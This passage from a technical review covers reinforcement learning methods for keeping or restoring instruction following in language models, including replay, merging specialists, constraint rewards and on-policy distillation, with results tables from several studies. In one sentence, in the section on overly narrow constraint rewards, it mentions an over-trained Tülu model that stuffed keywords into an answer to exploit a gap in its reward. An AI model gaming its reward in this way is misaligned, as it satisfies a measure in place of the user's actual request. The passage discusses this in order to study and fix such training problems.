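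RECAP beat equal weights on all nine tests. Its largest lead was almost 8 points, on questions about photographs taken by blind people. That lead is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show how much of it was due to chance.

RECAP also shortened the model's reasoning on the target task to about 27 words per question, compared with 67 after training on reasoning alone. Phan and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, since accuracy didn't fall. The experiment didn't measure constraint following or the readability of the text.

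### Training on everything together, in sequence, or separately

Developers who want one model to be good at several tasks can use reinforcement learning on all of them at once, train on one task after another, or train separate specialist models and merge them.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) compared joint training with merging specialist models in *To Mix or To Merge*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base by SFT on 14 million examples, nearly a third of them chat. From that model, they used GRPO to train five specialists (maths, coding, science, constraint following and tool use) and one joint model on all five domains.

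| Model | Maths (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | IFEval | IFBench | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.04% | 55.92% | 79.48% | 38.44% | 48.0 |
| Maths specialist | 77.66% | 59.59% | 80.59% | 40.14% | 55.3 |
| Coding specialist | 61.61% | 65.00% | 78.74% | 39.46% | 51.3 |
| Constraint specialist | 67.81% | 60.80% | 90.94% | 59.52% | 55.5 |
| Merged specialists | 81.15% | 60.84% | 92.61% | 54.76% | 61.0 |
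| Joint model | 81.20% | 63.21% | 93.53% | 61.22% | 61.2 |

The maths specialist is among the best evidence on whether narrow reinforcement learning harms an assistant. It gained over 21 points on AIME in 400 steps, and its scores on both constraint tests, IFEval and IFBench, rose slightly. The coding and science specialists each lost less than a point on IFEval, or three to four prompts out of 541, and gained a little on IFBench. None of the three runs included constraint data, and none lost as much as a point on either test, so mixing in such data would have had little damage to prevent.

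The joint and merged models did about equally well. Joint training took 63.7% of the computing time that the five specialists needed, partly because it ran for 1,000 steps and they ran for 2,000 in total. The joint model also matched or beat the maths specialist at maths, so training on the other domains didn't harm its maths ability.

The merging method matters a great deal. Averaging the five specialists' weights keeps only a fifth of each one's changes, and the resulting model averaged just 53.7 across the nine tests. The merged model in the table uses TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues chose TIES because it had the best average on these same tests, which slightly inflates its result. Several other methods came within a point of that average, but their IFBench scores ranged from 53.7% to 62.6%,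 so the average is a poor basis for choosing a method when following constraints matters.

Wang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between KL divergence and changes in performance during merging or joint training. A model can diverge far from a specialist model and still perform just as well, so KL divergence is a poor predictor of lost performance here.

### Learning one task after another

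In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on related reasoning tasks one after another, using two task sequences for Qwen3-4B and three for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each run divided 500 training steps among its tasks. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points on average, but the final models still reached just 88% of the performance of models trained on all the tasks jointly.

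To find out where the rest of the gap came from, they split the final average score into parts:

$$\text{final}=\text{start}+\frac{T-1}{T}F+L+\frac{T-1}{T}B.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $F$ is the average gain on a task before its own turn, $L$ is the gain during its turn, and $B$ is the change afterwards, which is negative if the model forgets. In a sequence of ten text puzzles, the model started at 17.5%, with $F$ = 17.2, $L$ = 15.4 and $B$ = 1.6. The sequential model therefore reached 17.5 + 15.5 + 15.4 + 1.4, or about 49.8%, while the joint model reached 65.3%. Since $B$ was positive, the sequential model had not forgotten on average, and it scored lower because it had learned less.

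The forgetting is far milder than the 17.7-point average fall in *RL Forgets!*, where a model learned to read medical images, find routes and solve other visual tasks. Most of the gap is probably because *RL Forgets!* trained for about four times as many steps and on tasks that had less in common. In the text puzzles, 82% of pairs of tasks had gradients that pointed in broadly the same direction, so practising one puzzle tended to help with the others.

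Luo, Zhang and colleagues then added their replay method, Continual Prompt Replay, which replaces up to half of each batch with prompts from earlier tasks. It picks prompts that the model solved 24% to 70% of the time when it last tried them, with priority to those closest to 50%, and the current model writes new responses to them. The total number of responses stays the same, and a run took 14.8 hours instead of 14.6.

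With replay, the final models reached 103% of the joint models' performance on average. One visual sequence, at about 120%, raised that average, and the other four ranged from 94% to 103%. Replay raised the final score by 6.4 points over plain sequential training. The gain came entirely from the models learning more, since forgetting got slightly worse. In one visual sequence, scores on earlier tasks fell by 18 points after training moved on to later tasks.

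In the text puzzles, replay helped only when the responses were new. The final score was 63.3% with new responses, 49.9% without replay, and 47.5% with responses that an earlier version of the model had written. Penalizing changes to important weights scored 65.0% in this sequence but did worse than replay on average.

They also tested a KL penalty that used prompts from earlier tasks for half of its data, because penalising change only on the current task is a weakness. Compared with plain sequential training, reduced forgetting added 5.4 points to the final score, but the models also learned less from each new task, which lowered it by 5.0 points. A penalty that includes earlier prompts can therefore protect old abilities, though here weaker learning of new ones offset most of the benefit.

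All the tasks in these sequences involve reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about tasks like writing emails or keeping to word limits, whose gradients may have less in common with those of puzzles.

### How developers combine their goals

According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both used joint reinforcement learning across domains, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialist models and then combined them. Wang and colleagues add that most published reports of such training don't compare the two approaches in detail. The reports are therefore weak evidence of which approach is better, though they are good evidence of what developers do.

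Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes another model built from specialists. Microsoft trained one specialist for science and maths, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into a single model. Because helpfulness has its own specialist, a developer can change the helpfulness reward without repeating the maths training.

Developers can also combine specialists by distillation. This works like the self-distillation described earlier, except that the model learns to match the probabilities of the specialist for each kind of prompt. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, distillation scored about the same as the better merging methods but needed around 970 more hours of computing.

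Results from MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a model that handles images, hint that mixing helps in practice. Its developers trained it with both automatic checks and rewards based on human preferences. Phan and colleagues compared several reasoning models with the models they were trained from on six tests of perception and similar skills. MiMo-VL scored close to its starting model, while the others generally scored lower than theirs. Phan and colleagues suspect that the mixed training explains this difference, but they can't confirm it because MiMo-VL's developers haven't disclosed how they sampled or weighted the data, and the models differ in other ways too.

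### Problems that a model solves and then fails

Forgetting can also happen within a single run on a single task. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on visual reasoning problems and tracked which validation problems it could solve. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. Accuracy didn't reveal this because the model was also solving new problems.

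This can happen with GRPO because a problem contributes nothing to training when all eight responses to it are correct. Updates from other problems can still change how the model handles that problem, and nothing in training counters those changes until the model starts getting it wrong.

Qin and colleagues' method, ReMind, reviews such problems before they have slipped far:

1. When all of the model's responses to a new problem are correct, the problem joins a queue with a probability of 25%.
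2. Every fifth step, problems from the front of the queue replace 10% of the batch, so reviews make up about 2% of training.
3. The current model writes new responses. If they are all correct, the problem leaves the queue. Otherwise it contributes to the update and goes to the back of the queue.

In 1,275 reviews, 21% of the problems produced at least one wrong response. This could be due to chance rather than forgetting. If a model has a 97% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 78% chance of getting all eight responses right, so about 22% of reviews would include an error even if the model never changed.

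The count of forgotten validation problems has the same weakness. A problem that the model solves half the time will soon count as solved, and will then look forgotten in about half of the later tests. Comparisons between methods are more reliable, because chance affects both counts in a similar way. Of the roughly 500 problems each method had solved at some point, standard GRPO ended with about 190 forgotten and ReMind with about 155.

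Qin and colleagues also tested the timing of review. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further performance on those problems had fallen behind by the time review began. This is better evidence of real forgetting than the raw counts.

ReMind raised the average score on eight image benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06 and took up about 3% of the running time. Three further runs averaged 64.18 and differed by less than 0.1 points, so luck in the ReMind runs is unlikely to explain the gain. Reviewing random problems from earlier in the run, with the same 2% of the budget, raised the average to 62.92, so most of the gain seems to come from seeing old problems again rather than from using the queue to choose them.

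The same property of GRPO affects replay meant to protect instruction following. Suppose a developer mixes in prompts that ask for emails within a word limit, and the model meets the limit every time. These prompts take up part of the batch but have no other effect on training. Once one response in eight exceeds the limit, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, and training starts to correct the problem. Replay with GRPO therefore corrects small declines as they appear. Replayed example answers trained with a supervised loss, as in PPO-ptx, influence the model at every step, whether or not its instruction following has started to decline.

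### How much to replay

The right share depends on how strongly the target task conflicts with the abilities to be kept. Suppose the two gradients have the same length and a cosine similarity of $-c$, so a higher $c$ means more conflict. If a fraction $\rho$ of each update comes from replayed data, a small step leaves the old ability unharmed when

$$\rho\ge\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

At the smallest such share, progress on the target task slows to $1-c$ of its full speed. A mild conflict of 0.1 requires 9% replay, and the target task keeps 90% of its speed. A conflict of 0.5 requires 33% replay and halves the speed. If the gradients are exactly opposed, half the update must come from replay and the target task makes no progress. Real gradients differ in length and change during training, so developers can't calculate the right share in advance. But because the share depends on the amount of conflict,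 no single share suits every run.

The share of other data mixed into training varies widely between experiments. Qin and colleagues tried review shares of 1%, 2%, 4% and 10% and got average scores of 62.98, 64.06, 63.19 and 62.83. All four were well above the score for GRPO without review, and the larger shares may have taken too much time from new problems. Their reviews cover the same kind of problem as the rest of the run, so there was probably little conflict between the two. Continual Prompt Replay used replayed prompts for up to half of each batch, and InstructGPT used far more ordinary text than reinforcement learning data.

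A developer training an assistant on maths could start with a small share of other data, such as 5% or 10%, and raise it only if scores on retention tests begin to fall. The results for the maths specialist suggest that some runs won't need any.

### When the old data are unavailable

Many developers start from an open model whose training data they have never seen, but they can still mix substitute data into training. Phan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL, using public datasets for the skills they wanted to keep.

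Developers can replay old prompts without keeping the old responses. Continual Prompt Replay stores each prompt with the information needed to check an answer. Each entry takes up about 1.24 kilobytes, so 100,000 prompts need roughly 125 megabytes. For word limits and similar constraints, developers can write new prompts and a short program to check the responses.

Writing quality is harder to protect, because no program can check it. The simplest option is to have the starting model answer ordinary requests before training begins, keep the good answers and mix them into training as supervised examples. There should be many varied examples. When Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model repeatedly on a few of its own correct answers, it lost 34.6 points on other tests.

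### Abilities outside the mixture

Even a broad mixture leaves out some abilities, and these can get worse. Wang and colleagues asked their models to read their own reasoning and judge whether the resulting answer was correct, an ability that none of the five domains rewarded. When judging their IFEval answers, the starting model scored 72.3, the merged model 79.1 and the joint model 27.5. On graduate-level science questions, the starting model scored 73.4 and the joint model 42.6. The joint model had the best average on the ordinary tests, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the loss.

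Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to competing gradients from different domains. The joint run was also two and a half times as long as any specialist's, which might have caused the loss by itself. Testing the joint model after 400 steps would help separate the two explanations.

Including training data for an ability doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it either. Phan and colleagues replayed exercises in reading text from images, but three of the four models they trained on mixtures with fixed weights scored lower on OCRBench than both the starting model and the model trained on reasoning alone. Perhaps the exercises were too different from the test.

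Users combine demands that developers tend to sample separately for training. For example, a mixture of plain maths problems and emails with word limits contains no maths problems with word limits, which MathIF tests. Such problems are easy to add because a program can check both the answer and the length. Requests in each language that users write in are also worth including, as are long conversations in which an early instruction still applies.

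## Can instruction following be trained back in?

Developers can reward a model for meeting constraints, or train it to copy an earlier version of itself that still follows instructions. Both methods have worked in experiments, but constraint rewards can make answers worse in other ways, and copying can disturb abilities that didn't need repair. Simpler fixes, such as repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning, improved compliance but reduced accuracy somewhat.

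### Turning constraints into a reward

A program can score some constraints, but others, such as "write for a six-year-old", need a judge, usually another language model. The developer then has to combine the scores for all of a prompt's constraints into one reward.

The model learns very little from hard prompts when the reward is hard accuracy, which gives credit only if a response meets every constraint. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the model meets each one half the time, independently. Only 3% of its responses meet all five, so 78% of groups of eight responses contain no success and give GRPO no training signal.

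Soft accuracy averages the results, which gives partial credit but hides which constraint the response broke. If a prompt has three constraints, a response that exceeds the word limit and another that uses banned commas may both score 2/3.

Pyatkin and colleagues give partial credit, with a weighted reward for each constraint a response meets. They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and constraint checks. GRPO raised the 8B Tülu 3 model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 89.7%, while DPO lowered it to 79.7%. GRPO trains on the model's own responses, whereas the DPO examples came from five other models, which may explain part of the difference.

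Constraint rewards also work on models that have already been through other reinforcement learning. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on maths, search, customer service and constraints, in that order. Its IFEval score fell from 46.0% to 43.3% after the maths stage and to 39.8% after search, then reached 84.8% after the constraint stage. The final score is far above the original, so the constraint stage mostly taught the model something new rather than restoring what it had lost. That stage also raised accuracy on one set of search questions from 14.6% to 33.5%, but lowered the score on retail customer service from 34.0% to 29.6%.

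Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained the same starting model separately with two sets of rewards. The first set, which covered maths, multiple-choice questions, structured output and workplace tools, lowered the model's score on a test of instruction following in Indian languages from 40.5% to 33.1%. The second set added rewards for following instructions in Indian languages and for answering in the right language, plus a penalty for repetition, and raised the starting model's score to 60.0%. They changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which addition mattered most.

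### Building easier prompts

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) turn a request with up to five constraints into a series of prompts, one with the first constraint, one with the first two, and so on. A model that nearly always fails the full prompt can still earn rewards on the shorter ones.

The same series provides training data for judging constraints that a program can't check. Suppose one prompt asks for a poem about a cat, and the next adds "in the style of Shakespeare". The response to the longer prompt serves as an example that meets the new constraint, and the response to the shorter prompt as one that doesn't. A classifier trained on many such pairs estimates the probability that a response meets a given constraint.

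People don't have to label these examples, but some labels will be wrong because the model may, for instance, fail to imitate Shakespeare when asked. On 50 sets of responses that people had ranked, the classifier's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs. QwQ-32B reached 0.73 as a judge, but it took almost 36 seconds per set, compared with 0.3 seconds for the classifier.

During GRPO, the reward is the average of the program's checks and the classifier's probabilities. Ren and colleagues trained four reasoning models this way, with these results:

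| Model | IFEval (loose) | FollowBench | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3% → 58.8% | 22.7% → 26.4% | 39.8% → 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7% → 71.7% | 41.7% → 49.1% | 55.2% → 60.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7% → 87.1% | 60.4% → 63.8% | 68.5% → 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-R | 72.3% → 83.9% | 49.4% → 52.7% | 63.3% → 66.7% |

The last model provides the closest test of whether lost instruction following can be restored. Ren and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,361 reasoning examples, which lowered its FollowBench score from 55.1% to 49.4%. Training with the constraint rewards recovered a little over half of that loss. On IFEval, however, it finished 10 points above the original instruct model, so a developer who tested only IFEval would have thought the repair was complete.

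Reasoning scores changed little. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.0% on six tests of reasoning and knowledge both before and after training. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 38.7% to 36.0%, while its score on a logic test rose from 69.5% to 71.9%. About a third of the 20,000 training prompts were maths or science problems with a reward for correct answers. The experiment shows that combining correctness rewards with constraint rewards can preserve reasoning while improving instruction following, but it doesn't show that constraint rewards alone would do so.

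When Ren and colleagues removed the easier prompts, the 7B model still reached 67.7% on IFEval, so those prompts account for 4 of the 10 points it gained. GPT-4o wrote constraints for the prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning examples for the Qwen2.5 model, although the researchers describe the method as needing no external supervision.

### Reusing failed responses

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hindsight Instruction Replay, which keeps the original hard prompts and trains the model on partly successful responses. Suppose a user wants the train problem solved in under 100 words, with no commas, and with "hours" as the last word. The model writes 60 words without a comma but ends with "3 h".

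1. The response breaks one of the three constraints, so it earns 0 for the original prompt.
2. The method removes the unmet constraint, leaving a prompt that requires only the word limit and no commas.
3. The same response earns 1 for the rewritten prompt, and the model trains on both versions.

Training makes this response more likely when the prompt doesn't require "hours" and less likely when it does. This contrast identifies the broken constraint more clearly than a score of 2/3 would.

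For each prompt, the model writes six responses, and the method replays two that failed. Early in training, the method favours failed responses in which the model's word choices were uncertain. Later, it gives more weight to those that met most of their constraints.

Zhang and colleagues compared replay with the two simpler rewards on the same data. The table gives IFEval scores, with IFBench scores in brackets.

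| Model | Before | All-or-nothing | Averaged | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.2% (23.8%) | 77.6% (25.3%) | 79.1% (26.6%) | 83.6% (30.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6% (26.2%) | 76.2% (31.1%) | 77.3% (31.6%) | 81.0% (35.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 83.4% (29.9%) | 85.0% (34.1%) | 85.8% (36.9%) | 86.3% (40.5%) |

Replay did best in every comparison, though for Qwen3 it beat averaging the rewards by only about three prompts on IFEval. The choice of failures to replay also mattered. When they were chosen at random, the Llama model scored 79.9% on IFEval, barely better than with averaged rewards.

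The training data contained only instruction-following prompts, so this study is a better test than Ren and colleagues' of whether constraint rewards harm reasoning. Scores on 500 maths problems stayed the same or rose by up to 1.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the Llama model gained 2.8 points and Qwen3 lost 2.4. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the researchers used all of them, Qwen3's loss is too large to be sampling error.

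### When a constraint reward is too narrow

A constraint reward can itself be a narrow goal. In the train example, the replayed response would count as a success even if it gave the wrong time, unless the developer added correctness to the list of constraints. The over-trained Tülu model that filled its answer about a flower shop with keywords had learned to exploit a similar omission in its reward.

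Pyatkin and colleagues tried to close it by adding a learned reward model that rates the whole answer. If $V$ is the reward for meeting constraints and $S$ is the reward model's rating, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was around the reward model's average rating. With one constraint worth 1 point, a compliant answer earns 2 if it also gets a high rating and 0.5 if it doesn't. A highly rated answer that breaks the constraint earns nothing, so the constraint still has priority.

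| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Both rewards | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

Adding the second reward prevented most of the loss on ordinary requests, but the model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of the smaller gains, since the run with both rewards lasted 1,100 steps and the researchers' runs typically lasted about 2,000.

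A constraint reward can also cover too narrow a range of constraint types. After training on constraints alone, the model did much better on some types it had never practised. It met 48.1% of IFBench's word constraints, up from 7.0%, and 36.7% of its sentence constraints, up from 13.3%. But its overall IFBench score was less than half its IFEval score.

The format of the training conversations also matters. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations in which the user adds the constraint after seeing a first answer. The resulting model scored 81.5% on ordinary IFEval prompts, compared with 89.1% for a model trained on single requests. A model trained on both kinds scored 86.6% on IFEval and had the highest single-request IFBench score of the three.

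Developers can also try to repair the quality of answers in a later stage. Nvidia's report *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on constraints first, because this can lower scores on tests of human preference, and using RLHF later to improve how people would rate the answers. The model reached 83.13% on IFBench. The report calls the effect of RLHF on instruction following negligible in one place but says in another that the two can partly conflict. The difference may depend on whether RLHF includes responses without a reasoning trace. When Nvidia's developers used responses both with and without a trace, instruction following fell so far that they couldn't fully recover it, so they used only responses with one.

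### Copying an earlier model

If an earlier version of the model still has the lost ability, developers can use it as a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the damaged model writes a response and the earlier model assigns a probability to each token in it. Token $y_t$ then gets the advantage

$$A_t=\ln \pi_{\text{earlier}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the prompt forbids commas, but at some point in its answer the damaged model gives a comma a probability of 0.6, while the earlier model gives it 0.1. If the damaged model writes the comma, that token gets a score of ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and becomes less likely. If it writes "and" instead, with a probability of 0.2 under the damaged model and 0.5 under the earlier one, that token gets a score of ln(0.5/0.2), or +0.92, and becomes more likely.

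Averaged over the damaged model's responses, this advantage is the negative of the KL divergence from the earlier model. The KL penalty uses the same quantity, but here it is the whole objective, and developers apply it to prompts that exercise the lost ability. They don't need a program to check the constraints, and each token gets its own correction instead of sharing one score for the whole response. However, this training restores the earlier model's faults as well as its strengths.

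*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a way to train instruction following back in. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on those documents, either alone or mixed with ordinary chat requests that the original Qwen3-8B had answered. It then trained the fine-tuned model by distillation from the original, using chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

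| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation raised the IFEval score from 79% to 83%, recovering 4 of the 6 points lost, and the model answered more questions about the documents than before. The evidence for the recovery is modest, because a rise this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the two sets of results came from separate prompts. Trying to restore the model trained only on documents, which had lost 40 points, would have been a harder test.

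No mixture of documents and chat kept the original IFEval score, so mixed data can offer only limited protection. Even SFT on Qwen3-32B's own answers lowered its instruction-following score at every practical learning rate. One possible reason is that each batch differs slightly from the model's usual output, which makes the model drift randomly.

### Repair after reinforcement learning

The damage in the Thinking Machines experiment came from supervised training, so it doesn't show whether distillation can repair losses from reinforcement learning. Raj and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained their improved Indic model further with a reward from another language model acting as a judge. Its score on a programming test rose by 13.2 points, but it lost two useful habits:

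- It began to wrap short answers in full sentences, which cost it 24 to 38 points on tests that expect only a phrase copied from a passage.
- It often failed to translate into English when asked, and copied the source text instead. The share of these translations in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

The first attempt, mixing automatically checked tasks into the judge's training, didn't work. In 35% to 49% of the groups from those tasks, the responses were all correct or all wrong, so those groups contributed nothing to the training.

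Distillation from the model before the judge's training recovered 81% of the loss across the six tests that had got worse. The model kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three-quarters of its gains in code and maths. The 29,988 prompts included maths and multiple-choice questions but no translation or phrase-copying, so the repair carried over to tasks that weren't in the data.

This version of distillation may have helped, because it penalised the KL divergence in both directions, using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. GRPO's penalty uses only one direction, which does little by itself to restore behaviour that the model has almost stopped producing.

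Averaging the two models' weights equally preserved more of the judge's gains than distillation did, but recovered only 41% of the loss on the phrase-copying tests, compared with 84% for distillation. Moving the weights further in the direction of the judge's training made those losses worse.

But the model's English IFEval score, which hadn't needed repair, fell by 2.6 points after distillation, and its score on school maths in Indian languages fell by 4.8. If the IFEval test had its usual 541 prompts, the model followed instructions on about 14 fewer, which could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that distillation can restore output habits after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test whether distillation can repair general constraint following after RLVR on maths.

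Other work also finds only partial recovery. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) uses checkpoints from earlier in a reinforcement learning run to teach the final model tasks it can no longer solve. Overall performance improved in all five domains tested, but the model still couldn't solve some of the lost tasks and got worse at others. *ACLArena* likewise finds that recovering one ability can weaken another.

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) concludes that reducing the measured gap between student and teacher does not by itself ensure better instruction following either. This conclusion is based on separate runs in which a small reasoning model learned from two teachers, a copy of itself with extra reinforcement learning on instructions and a larger reasoning model. Developers should therefore choose a teacher that clearly passes the retention tests, and keep running those tests during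 the repair.

### When to repair

Developers can wait until the end of training to repair instruction following. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final distillation stage in which checkpoints from earlier stages serve as the model's teachers, each on prompts from its own training stage. This requires developers to store those checkpoints.

In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) tested an alternative that stores only the previous version of the model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following in separate stages, each from a specialist model. Without any repair, it finished 6.2 points below a model that had learned from all five specialists together. Adding a final stage with every stored checkpoint closed 5.9 points of that gap. Mixing old prompts into each stage, with the previous version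 as the teacher for those prompts, closed 5.8 points. Both repairs tended to lower the score on the newest subject. The damage in this experiment came from distillation rather than reinforcement learning.

Developers can also train one model with constraint rewards and have another copy it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a specialist model on constraints for 1,400 steps, starting from a model that was already strong at maths and reasoning. A final model then learns from the specialist on constraint prompts and from the earlier model on everything else. This lets the developers train heavily on constraints in a model that users never see, and copy its behaviour only where they want it.
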